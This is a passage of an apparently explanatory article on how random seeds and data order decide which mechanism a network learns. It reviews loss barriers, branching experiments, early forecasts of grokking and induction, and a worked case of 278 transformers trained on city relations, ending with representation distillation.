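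Using the barrier avoids this mistake, but a barrier can also appear between networks that compute exactly the same function. Suppose that two copies of He and colleagues' network for modular addition are identical except that two neurons have swapped places. Halfway between the copies, each of those neurons has the average of the two sets of weights, which could raise the loss.

Kwok and colleagues checked for this by rearranging the neurons of one copy of ResNet-20 to match the other as closely as they could, but the barriers did not fall. Pairs with higher barriers between them also tended to differ more in the activity of a late layer. Both results suggest that the copies had come to compute different things, although the matching method might have missed a better arrangement.

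Linearly connected networks can still give different answers on individual examples, so a low barrier doesn't prove identical behaviour either. Even the copies with no barrier differed somewhat in their internal activity. Experiments by Summers and Dinneen also suggest that different outcomes become fixed at different times. They trained networks identically at first, then introduced noise at different points. The spread in final accuracy was almost as large when the noise began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it shrank only gradually for later starting points. Frankle and colleagues found that a similar network had settled into a low-loss region after 3% of training. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but a network can plausibly settle into a region long before all its answers are fixed.

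Researchers therefore need to label the mechanism of each finished copy. In modular addition, they can list the frequencies each copy uses. Where they can't identify the mechanism directly, they can test the copy on inputs for which the candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs.

### Connected groups that share a strategy

In one case, linear connection did correspond to a difference in how networks generalize. The clusters of text classifiers that Saphra used as an example come from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). For one of their tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they compared 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned. The models differed only in data order and in the starting weights of the last layer.

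To group the models, they used the convexity gap, a stricter version of the loss barrier. It is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two models, so it also detects bumps that a comparison with only the two endpoints would miss. The models fell into two groups, of 88 and 12, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between them.

The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words will get such pairs wrong. The larger group averaged 30% on these pairs and the smaller group 10%, though they scored about the same on ordinary examples (84.4% and 83.9%). The smaller group seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger group took more account of grammar but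 was still unreliable, since random guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

This result is useful because Juneja and colleagues could group the models without the special test sentences, using the loss on ordinary examples or even on the training set alone. But the link between connection and strategy does not always hold. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, showed no clear groups. When the researchers trained BERT's last layer alone before training the rest, the two groups largely disappeared. The plain distance between two sets of weights also grouped the models well, as the barrier did.

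Before using barriers as a shortcut on a new task, a researcher should label the mechanisms of some models directly and check whether the labels match the groups.

### Runs that never settle

A branching experiment relies on each copy ending with one identifiable outcome, but some runs don't end that way. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied the question-forming task that Zhao and colleagues also used, in which a model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. They trained models from 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures and tested them every 2,000 steps on sentences where the two rules give different results.

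Every model reached 100% accuracy on examples like those in its training data. On the special test sentences, some runs settled at either 100% accuracy, which fits the main-auxiliary rule, or 0%, which fits the first-auxiliary rule. Others kept alternating between high and low accuracy, and some were still doing so after 300,000 steps.

To measure this, Qin and colleagues averaged the size of the change in accuracy from each checkpoint to the next. A run that goes from 0% to 40%, then 10%, then 60% has changes of 40, 30 and 50 points, which average 40. A run with stable accuracy has an average near zero. Across the five main data mixtures, all the stable runs ended at 0% or 100%.

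The mixture of training sentences affected how likely a run was to learn each rule. Sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", favoured the main-auxiliary rule, while simpler sentences favoured the first-auxiliary rule. When one kind dominated, most runs settled on the rule it favoured. With a more even mixture, more runs failed to settle, and those that did settle could learn either rule.

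The variety of sentence structures in the training data also mattered. Among training sets that favoured the main-auxiliary rule, those with fewer than five structures produced stable runs that had memorized particular structures without learning a general rule. Runs were unstable with roughly 5 to 20 structures and reliably learned the rule with 50 or more. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has adopted one of the two rules everywhere, so a researcher also has to check the level of accuracy.

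These runs need a third label, such as "unsettled", because otherwise their label would depend on when training stopped. A practical rule is to assign one of the other two labels only when several of the last checkpoints give the same result.

A parent's current behaviour also doesn't reliably show whether its outcome is fixed. With the original training data for this task, every run scored 0% on the special sentences for a period just after it had learned the training examples. At that point, all the runs appeared to have learned the first-auxiliary rule, but many later moved away from it.

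### Measuring the remaining uncertainty

With only two copies per checkpoint, a researcher can see that the outcome was still open if the copies differ, but learns little if they agree. Two copies will agree half the time even if each rule is equally likely. More copies give a better estimate, which one can express in bits. If a share p of the copies ends with one of two outcomes, the remaining uncertainty is

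−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose a researcher takes four checkpoints from one run, trains 20 copies from each with different data orders, and labels the rule each copy ends up following.

| Branching step | First-auxiliary rule | Main-auxiliary rule | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 7 | 13 | 0.93 bits |
| 4,000 | 2 | 18 | 0.47 bits |
| 16,000 | 0 | 20 | 0 bits in the sample |

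The starting weights of this run do not determine at all which mechanism the network will learn. The outcome is mostly determined between steps 1,000 and 16,000, so a search for the cause should focus on those steps.

The zero in the last row is only an estimate. If each copy had a 10% chance of ending with the first-auxiliary rule, all 20 would still agree about 12% of the time. Agreement among all 20 copies lets us rule out a chance above about 14% with 95% confidence, so up to 0.58 bits of uncertainty could remain. If 100 copies agreed, the limit would be about 3%.

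The split also limits how accurately anyone can predict the outcome from the weights. At step 4,000, the best guess for any copy is that it will learn the main-auxiliary rule, and that guess is right about 90% of the time. Even someone who knew every weight at that step could do no better without also knowing the order of the remaining training data. At step 0, no measurement of this run's starting weights could predict its outcome better than a coin toss.

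Other seeds may give different curves. Copies from one set of starting weights might split 19 to 1 at step 0 and copies from another 10 to 10, so a claim about a training recipe requires many parent runs. The average uncertainty over enough parent runs can't increase as training goes on, because a later checkpoint contains at least as much information about the final outcome as an earlier one. It can increase within a single run, for example if a rule that most copies from an early checkpoint learn becomes less common among copies from a later one. The number of continuations grows quickly, since 10 parent runs with four checkpoints each and 20 copies per checkpoint require 800.

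The curve shows when the outcome becomes fixed, but not which feature of the network fixes it. All 20 copies made at step 16,000 start with the same weights, so they share every feature the network has at that point. If a particular attention head had formed by then and the weights in the first layer had also grown, either change could be responsible, or neither. The researcher could test the attention head by disabling it in 20 more copies made at step 16,000, training them to the end, and checking whether they all still follow the main-auxiliary rule. If some don't, disabling the head affects which rule the network learns, though the researcher would also need to do comparable damage to other heads as a control.

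## How to forecast the outcome from an early checkpoint

A branching experiment can show that a run's outcome is mostly fixed by, say, step 4,000, but not what to measure at that step to predict it. To look for such a measurement, researchers train many networks with the same recipe but different seeds, examine each at an early checkpoint, and build a rule that predicts how new runs will end.

### The procedure

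1. Define the outcome and write down how to label it.
2. Choose the step at which to make the forecast.
3. Choose the measurements.
4. Set some whole runs aside and build the rule on the others.
5. Score the rule on the runs set aside, and compare it with the base rate and with a rule that uses only the loss and the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights, a measure of their overall size).

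The first step is to choose the label for success, because the base rate depends on it. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. In most of the training examples, checking whether the largest number is odd or even also gave the right answer. In the test examples, this shortcut was always wrong. With one group of settings, 21 of 30 seeds got every test example right at some point, but 15 of the 21 later fell back almost to the shortcut. The base rate is 70% if success means ever reaching a perfect score, and 20% if it means keeping it. A researcher who chose the label after seeing the results could pick whichever one fit the forecast.

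A base rate also applies to only one training recipe. With less weight decay, the share of successful seeds rose from 0% when the shortcut worked for half of the training examples to 77% when it worked for 90%. A rule built on a mixture of these settings could score well by detecting the setting, even if it couldn't predict which seeds would succeed within each one.

The checkpoint used for the forecast should come before the outcome is visible, and branching experiments can narrow the range of checkpoints to try. If a researcher tries 20 checkpoints and reports the best score, that score will be too high, so the researcher should choose the checkpoint using only the runs used to build the forecasting rule. Those runs alone should also determine which measurements to use and any averages used to put them on a common scale.

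The comparison with loss and weight norm is necessary because many other measurements can mostly be predicted from them. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) took fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients of small transformers. Weight norm, training loss and test loss together typically predicted about 90% of the variation in each measurement.

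*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) compares a new warning signal for grokking with the weight norm in networks trained on modular addition. Grokking is the late success on new sums that Minegishi and colleagues saw after memorization. The signal rises when a simple linear model no longer fits recent changes in the network's confidence in the right answers. On held-out seeds it scored 0.93, meaning that a run that grokked had a 93% chance of ranking above one that didn't (guessing gives 50%). But in a separate comparison on 22 runs, the highest weight norm reached in each run scored 0.98, while the highest value of the new signal scored only 0.41. Those runs differed in weight decay as well as seed, so the norm may only have reflected the weight decay setting. When both measures were used as timed alarms, with thresholds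 set to allow the same rate of false alarms on other seeds, the new signal caught 75% of the grokking runs and the norm caught none.

A signal that ranks runs well can still be a poor alarm. At the threshold that Wang and colleagues had fixed in advance, the signal caught four of the five held-out runs that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps in advance. But it also went off in six of the 12 runs that didn't grok, so six of its ten alarms were false. On another set of seeds, the same threshold caught none of the grokking runs.

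### Oscillations in the loss

Tracking the training loss takes no extra computation, because the software already calculates it. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that the loss oscillated in runs that went on to grok. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 97. In one typical run, the network had memorized its training sums by step 300 but took about 7,000 steps to answer all the new ones correctly. A reliable sign in the first few hundred steps would therefore save most of the computation needed to search for good settings.

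To measure the oscillation, they treated the loss as a signal in time, removed its slow trend and took its Fourier transform F. The spectral energy adds up the strength of all the frequencies ω, and by a standard theorem it is, up to a constant factor, the same as the total squared size of the swings:

∫ |F(ω)|² dω = ∫ L(t)² dt

Here L(t) is the loss at time t with the trend removed. Notsawo and colleagues calculated this energy over the first 400 steps for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then mapped the early energy and the accuracy on new sums after 10,000 steps across these combinations, and the two maps looked similar.

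The similarity is suggestive, but it concerns settings rather than seeds. The learning rate and weight decay are known before training starts, so a stricter test would check whether the oscillations improve on a forecast from those settings alone. Notsawo and colleagues also note that a high learning rate can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. To test their signal on seeds, a researcher would have to fix one recipe that groks with some seeds but not others, then check on new runs whether the energy of the early oscillations separates the two groups.

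### States and detours

Another approach is to record general statistics of the weights throughout training and look for patterns in how they change. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a hidden Markov model in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. The model assumes that training passes through a small number of unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values for the statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The researchers fit the model by searching for the states and transition probabilities that best explain the recorded sequences.

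Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks per task and recorded 14 statistics at each checkpoint, including the norm, average and spread of the weights. After fitting the model, they assigned every checkpoint to a state and drew a map with an arrow for each transition that occurred in at least one run. They labelled each arrow with the statistics that changed and mattered most for recognizing the new state.

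For addition modulo 113, every run began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went there directly, and their weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Some slower runs first went through state 2, where the norm had fallen by only 0.59 standard deviations. Others went through state 5, where it had fallen by 2.08, and then through state 2. The fastest runs therefore had an intermediate drop.

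To see which states were associated with delay, the researchers used linear regression to predict the step at which each run reached 90% accuracy on new sums from the share of its checkpoints spent in each state. The regression accounted for 97.7% of the variation between runs. They call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to reach 90% accuracy later. States 2 and 5 are both detours.

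Hu and colleagues say this is not a forecast, because the shares come from the complete run. Part of the fit is probably just arithmetic, since a run that succeeds late has less time left to spend in the final state. But when runs split up early, a researcher could use the map to note which path a new run takes and predict from that. After Hu and colleagues removed two stabilizing features from an image classifier, its runs took one of two paths out of the first state. Runs on one path needed about 3,500 steps on average to reach the target accuracy, and runs on the other needed about 7,300. With the stabilizing features in place, all 40 runs followed the same path, and the equation explained almost none of the variation between them.

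van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, tried to turn this method into a forecast for language models. They had ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes. At the largest size, 410 million weights, the time spent in each of five states explained 99% of the variation in final test scores. Two runs that suffered sudden jumps in loss and ended with poor scores produced most of that variation, so the result mainly shows that the method can recognize those two. Ten runs are also very few for an equation of this kind. Because the five shares add up to one, four of them are free to vary, and four meaningless measurements would explain about 44% of the variation in ten runs by chance.

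When van der Wal and colleagues used only the first part of each run, the prediction failed unless that part extended to about step 120,000 of 143,000. The two bad runs left the usual path long before their scores dropped, so an earlier warning may be possible, but two examples are too few to build and test one.

### Warnings of failure on new kinds of input

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, built a forecast that uses only information available when the forecast is made. Small image classifiers had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a coloured pixel in the corner of every training image indicated the correct group. Many runs were about equally accurate with and without the pixel for some time, then began to depend on it, and their accuracy on images without it fell behind. Monin dated this change to the first step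 at which the accuracy gap exceeded 5 percentage points, provided that the gap was also above 5 points in at least 81 of the next 90 steps.

The forecasting rule used nine signals from training, including the loss, the gradient's size, the weight norm and the network's average confidence. It never received the images without the pixel. Monin calculated each signal's current value and its mean, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps, which gave 36 numbers. Logistic regression then used a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate the probability that the change would come within the next 200 steps.

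Monin scored the rule on equal numbers of windows from shortly before the change and from earlier in the same runs, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table also gives the false-alarm rate, the average share of windows flagged in runs where the change never happened.

| Information used | Accuracy, held-out runs | Accuracy, two new sets of runs | False-alarm rate, all three sets |
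|---|---|---|---|
| Training step only | 0.50 | – | – |
| Current values | 0.63 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Means over 100 steps | 0.71 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.09–0.13 |
| All four summaries | 0.74 | 0.72 and 0.71 | 0.03 |

The rule therefore relies on more than how long the network has trained, and recent history matters much more than the latest values. Without training loss and accuracy, the rule still scored 0.71 on the held-out runs. But the remaining signals may partly reflect the loss, because a network's confidence usually rises as its loss falls.

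The rule did not transfer well to another architecture. When Monin applied it unchanged to a fully connected network, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A version that used only signals from the weights and gradients fell from 0.65 to 0.38, which is worse than guessing. A version that used only the confidence of the outputs and how evenly probability was spread across them barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.65. Signals that mean the same thing in both networks seem safer, though this is one comparison, with 49 runs of the second network.

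### When a change comes and which mechanism comes

Monin's rule predicts that a change is near, but a researcher could not use it at step 500 to predict which runs will eventually come to depend on the pixel. Forecasting when a run will change and forecasting which runs will change require different scores and baselines, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most thorough forecast of when a model will acquire induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Attention heads that look at the preceding token, called previous-token heads, form first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same recipe but different seeds, and all of them acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier a previous-token head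 passed a fixed strength, the earlier the run tended to acquire induction (rank correlation 0.977). The head passed that strength a median of 975 steps before the model acquired induction.

The training loss gave an equally good ranking, but only 50 steps before the event. The ability was already emerging by then, so the loss was detecting it too late to count as a forecast. A forecast of timing therefore needs separate scores for accuracy and lead time. Howe also predicted a 300-step range for each run, calibrated on 15 seeds, and the event fell inside it for all 15 of the others. A single fixed range would have had to be nearly six times as wide to cover all 30 runs.

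To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. In a second artificial language, where attending to the preceding token was useful even without induction, all ten networks that could not learn induction set it off. Requiring early signs of copying in the outputs as well removed these false alarms. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the alarm and the event about 2.3 times as long, so the fixed lead of 975 steps failed. Multiplying the time of the alarm by 1.19 worked better, and predicted the event to within the stated range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

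Forecasting which mechanism a network will learn requires finding such a precursor for each candidate. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, changing only the starting weights. When they switched off the second attention layer in the finished networks, some still sorted perfectly and the rest failed almost completely. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists. This is a good test case because the two outcomes are easy to tell apart. Across 100 seeds, the base rate for the two-layer solution was 26%.

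A method that always predicts the one-layer solution would have about a 20% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 held-out runs right, so a score of 17 out of 20 would be weak evidence that a new method works. Gatmiry and colleagues list reliable early prediction of the solution as an open question.

Changing the scale of the starting weights did control the outcome, however. Raising the typical size of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 led all 100 seeds to learn the two-layer solution, and when the first layer's were raised to 0.012 instead, none did. Scale probably doesn't explain why seeds differ when both layers have the same nominal scale, because in a layer of 5,000 weights, chance changes the overall spread by only about 1% from seed to seed, far less than the 20% or 30% in these experiments. A property can therefore strongly affect the outcome when changed deliberately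 and still be nearly useless for predicting it when networks are initialized the usual way.

Loss is also likely to be more useful for forecasting when a network will learn a mechanism than which mechanism it will learn. In the question-forming experiments, Qin and colleagues found that training loss was consistent across seeds even though the runs settled on different rules or on none. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar inputs explains how well models generalize after fine-tuning.

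Confusing the two questions can also make the labels wrong. If training stops at step 10,000, a run that would have changed at step 12,000 looks the same as one that never would. Both should be labeled "not by step 10,000", and a rule that separates them from the runs that did change may only be detecting slow runs.

### Whether a measurement means the same in every run

All these rules assume that a measurement means the same thing in a new run as in the runs used to build them. Truong tested this assumption on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. The test was to predict how a checkpoint would respond to a disturbance, which is easier to measure repeatedly than how a run ends.

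From each checkpoint, Truong continued training in two copies with identical batches of examples. In one copy, weight decay was three times as strong for the first 200 steps. The response is the difference between the logarithms of the two test losses after 500 steps. Truong repeated this three times with different batches for each of 114 checkpoints and calculated

variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats) = 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094) = 0.934.

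A checkpoint's response was therefore highly reproducible, so it could in principle be predicted. The figure fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because the random choice of batches had increasing influence.

When a checkpoint's fifteen internal measurements differed from the run's average in ways that loss and weight norm didn't explain, its response tended to differ from the run's average too. The effect was modest, accounting for at most 17.5% of the remaining variation in held-out seeds. It is also of limited use for forecasting, because the run's average isn't known yet at an early checkpoint.

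Truong then tested whether the internal measurements could help match checkpoints across runs. For each checkpoint, a scoring rule picked the checkpoint with the most similar predicted response from another seed trained with a different weight decay. Adding the internal measurements to a rule based on weight norm and the two losses reduced the difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%.

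Adding fifteen columns of numbers to a rule can improve it even if they contain nothing new, so Truong checked this apparent success using placebo measurements. Suppose a checkpoint's norm and losses predict a value of 5.0 for some measurement, and the actual value is 5.3. The remainder, 0.3, is all that the measurement adds. The placebo keeps the 5.0 but replaces the 0.3 with the remainder from a different run, perhaps −0.2, which gives 4.8. It is still related to norm and loss in the same way, but its extra information comes from a different run.

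Truong repeated the matching with 100 such reshufflings. The median improvement from these placebos was 12.9%, and 30% of them matched or beat the real 16.1%. The real improvement is therefore not evidence that the extra information transfers between runs. Most of it probably arises because columns related to norm and loss help the rule fit the effects of those two variables more closely. Placebos made from noise, without that relation, gave an improvement of only about 3%.

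The experiment is evidence against a strong signal shared by all runs, but it could have missed a weak one. When Truong added an artificial signal of known strength to the measurements, the test detected it reliably only at a strength of about 0.71. The real measurements had a strength of 0.09 on the same scale.

### How a forecast can look better than it is

Successive windows of one run are nearly identical. In Monin's data, they share 99 of their 100 steps. A random split of the windows would put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so a rule could score well by memorising runs. Monin avoided this by splitting the runs before cutting them into windows. The uncertainty also depends on the number of runs. If 20 runs supply 400 windows each, an accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point when the windows are treated as independent. If predictions for windows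 from the same run tend to be right or wrong together, the true margin could be as large as 19 points.

Leaving out inconvenient runs has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks, drops the 30 that stalled or changed too early, and predicts 80% of the others correctly. That is 56 correct forecasts from 100 runs. Monin's accuracy figures cover only runs in which the change came after at least 500 steps, which nobody could know in advance. Monin scored the runs without a change separately, as false alarms. A safe rule is to drop a run only for a reason already visible at the forecast step.

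The opposite mistake is to measure after the network has already learned the mechanism being forecast. Howe's loss rule and the state shares in Hu and colleagues' equation both predict well because they are measured that late. A researcher can check for this mistake by testing for the outcome directly at the forecast step, for example by switching off the second attention layer in a half-trained sorting network. If the final mechanism is already present, the measurement may be a convenient way to recognize it, but we learn little from it about what led to that mechanism.

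Finally, a small set of seeds can miss an outcome altogether. If 5% of runs end in a certain way, the chance that 10 seeds include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a researcher needs n seeds such that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means using 59 seeds. Hu and colleagues recommend many seeds because only a few of their modular addition runs learned much faster than the rest.

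One example of an outcome is not enough to build a rule for predicting it, let alone test the rule. After a rule fitted with a single negative run failed, Howe required at least five negative runs on each side of every split. For an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs, the same minimum means finding ten such runs. That takes 200 seeds on average, and a little over 300 for a 95% chance of finding all ten.

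Accuracy is also a bad score for rare outcomes. When only one run in 20 has the outcome, always predicting "no" is right 95% of the time. A rule that caught every run with the outcome and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others would be right only about 90% of the time, but it would be far more useful, since about one in three of the runs it flagged would have the outcome.

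## A worked case with 278 training runs

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned each one on the same new task. That was enough networks to study an outcome that occurs in only about 5% of runs. They found a cause of the differences in outcome and moved it from one network to another, but they did not trace it back to the starting weights.

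### Cities known only through relations

The setup comes from Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). Its world is a flat map of 5,175 cities, of which 5,075 are real and 100 are invented ones in the Atlantic. Each city has a random number as its name. The training text consists of statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. Six other kinds of statement cover angles, triangle areas, perimeters, compass directions, whether two line segments cross, and whether a city lies inside the shape that others form. The network reads this text one character at a time and never sees a city's coordinates. (Half of the examples also introduce temporary places and do give their coordinates, but each example has new ones.)

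To predict these statements well, a network needs something like a map. Yang and Park looked for one in the network's representation of each city, meaning the numbers it computes when it processes the city's name, taken after the fifth of six layers. When Park trained a network on all seven kinds of statement and plotted the two main dimensions of its representations, the plot looked like a map of the world.

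Pretraining took 656,000 steps, and the seed determined both the starting weights and the data order. Fine-tuning then taught each network to give the signed angle between the line from a first city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. Each fine-tuning question used four cities from the same group, while the test questions mixed the groups. Suppose a network has a good map of each group, but its map of the Americas is rotated 90 degrees relative to the other. It will still get the angle between two American lines right, because both lines turn together, but its angle between an American line and a European one will be wrong by 90 degrees. Separate maps are therefore enough for the fine-tuning questions, but the test requires a joint map. The pretraining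 text mixed the groups freely, so every network had the information to build one.

### Similar loss, very different scores

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% range, but test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. For a stricter baseline, Yang and Park pretrained other networks on text that never related the two groups, and these scored up to 0.20. They therefore counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization across groups, and called the range below this threshold the null band.

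| Tier | Test accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 |
| Good | 0.30–0.40 | 12 |
| Boundary | 0.205–0.30 | 47 |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 |

The base rate for the top two tiers is therefore 15 in 278, or 5.4%. The tiers are cuts in a continuous score, the highest accuracy a run reached at any point in fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, two runs from the good tier finished at 0.25 and 0.27, so labeling by final accuracy would have moved both down a tier.

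Fine-tuning has its own random data order, which could have produced these differences. To check, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in scores, but this figure is inflated because they had chosen the seven to cover all the tiers. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6%, which is a better estimate for ordinary runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) had already reported a similar effect in BERT, where most of the variation in one measure of gender bias after further training came from differences between the pretrained models.

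The remaining variance matters most near the thresholds. When Yang and Park fine-tuned networks repeatedly, the three boundary networks scored from 0.09 to 0.35, while the two bad ones never exceeded 0.10 and the good and super ones never fell below 0.31. The top-tier labels are therefore fairly reliable, but many boundary runs could have ended up in another tier with a different fine-tuning seed.

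### Starting weights against data order

Yang and Park then took ten seeds and combined each seed's starting weights with every seed's data order. Ten of the 100 combinations were the original ones, and Yang and Park pretrained a network from scratch for each of the other 90.

Starting weights from high-scoring seeds did not also do well with other data orders, although they should have if the weights decided the outcome. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its starting weights with other data orders was −0.12. The correlation between the original score and the average score of the seed's data order with other starting weights was 0.02. The seed with the highest original score averaged 0.15 when its starting weights were used with other data orders and 0.18 when its data order was used with other starting weights.

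These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only ten seeds. The 95% range is about −0.70 to 0.55 for starting weights and −0.62 to 0.64 for data order, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of either.

The counts agree with the correlations. Of the 90 recombinations, 14 beat the null band and two reached the good tier. At the rates among the original 278 runs, about 20 of 90 fresh seeds would beat the band and about five would reach the good tier. Chance could explain the shortfall. But three of the ten original seeds were in the top two tiers, so the recombinations should have done better than fresh seeds if good starting weights or a good data order helped much by themselves.

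Yang and Park conclude that a high score depends on the combination of starting weights and data order. The best recombination scored 0.36, while the two seeds it came from scored 0.30 and 0.25. However, they trained only one network per combination and report no repeats with the same seed. The grid would look much the same if repeating a run exactly also changed its score.

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) reports this missing control for image generators. It used 24 networks trained with the same starting weights, data order and training noise, leaving only the rounding differences that arise when several graphics chips share the work. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the image-quality score was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. A few such repeats would show whether a combination in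 Yang and Park's grid reliably produces its score.

Even then, the combination might not matter in any way that a researcher could describe. If a tiny change to one weight affects pretraining on the cities as much as it affected the training of Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, each new combination would in effect give a new random result. On the present evidence, someone who could measure only the starting weights would probably predict these scores poorly.

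### Forecasts from loss, geometry and a probe

Yang and Park compared the loss curves of 47 runs over the first 5,000 steps and found that the tiers overlapped completely. They also measured accuracy on the pretraining tasks at 42 checkpoints in all 278 runs, and it did not separate the tiers at any checkpoint.

They next measured the geometry of each network's representation at the end of pretraining. The measurements included how well a linear formula could recover the cities' coordinates from it, how many dimensions it used, and how far apart the centres of the two groups were.

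They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula for reading the answer from a network's internal state. Before any fine-tuning, they gave each pretrained network 2,500 of the new angle questions and recorded the numbers that make up its state at the equals sign, where the answer should begin. They then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the cosine and sine of the correct angle, using only questions within one group. A high probe score on other such questions means that the network already computes something close to the answer but has not yet learned to output it.

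The table compares these measurements. The last column shows what share of the best tenth of runs, as ranked by each measurement, were in the top two tiers. By chance, this share would average 5.4%.

| Measurement | Correlation with test accuracy | Top-two-tier share of best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining loss | −0.41 | 7% |
| Geometric summaries | 0.16 or weaker | 8–12% |
| Linear probe | 0.32 | 26% |

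Loss has the strongest correlation across all runs, but it is poor at identifying the best ones. The tenth of runs ranked best by loss includes only two of the 15 runs in the top two tiers. The tenth ranked best by the probe includes seven, about five times as many as a random tenth would, but it misses eight and its other 20 runs are in lower tiers. The probe's advantage over loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of selected runs that are in the top two tiers is −4 to 41 percentage points. The probe was also the best selector of ten measurements, so its result would probably be somewhat worse on new seeds.

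The probe also requires a finished pretrained network, so it can't be used on the starting weights, and it needs the right answers to some of the new questions. It can forecast the result of fine-tuning, but not which representation a network will form during pretraining.

Yang and Park found a better sign of generalization by fine-tuning the networks with a penalty for changing their representations. Without the penalty, most runs learned the fine-tuning questions well whether or not they generalized, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of the same kind. With it, this accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and a run that generalized had a 95% chance of scoring higher than one that did not. Without the penalty, networks with poor representations had apparently fit the questions by changing those representations. This check needs no questions that mix the groups, but it requires fine-tuning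 every candidate.

### Copying a representation into another network

Yang and Park then tested whether the representation causes the difference. They first supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and test accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The tasks and settings differed somewhat from those of the main experiment. The result shows that a correct map is enough for good generalization, but because the networks used the supplied map instead of building their own, it does not show what separates naturally good runs from bad ones.

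For that, they used representation distillation, which trains one network (the recipient) to reproduce the internal state of another (the teacher). They added this term to the recipient's loss:

‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the list of 128 numbers after layer 5 at a given position in the text x. The term is the squared distance between the recipient's list and the teacher's, so reducing it moves the recipient's representation closer to the teacher's. They first reduced this term on ordinary pretraining text, then kept it while fine-tuning the recipient on questions within one group.

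With a super run as the teacher, the scores of two bad runs rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.07 to 0.27. Pulling each bad run towards its own original representation instead left both in the null band, so holding the representation still does not alone explain the gain.

Another control was behaviour distillation, which trains the recipient to match the teacher's probabilities for the next character. The text, number of steps and fine-tuning procedure were the same as before. The recipients' most likely next character matched the teacher's slightly more often (83–84% of the time, up from 81%), but both recipients scored only 0.07 on the test. Making the behaviour term five times as strong raised the scores only to 0.11 and 0.10.

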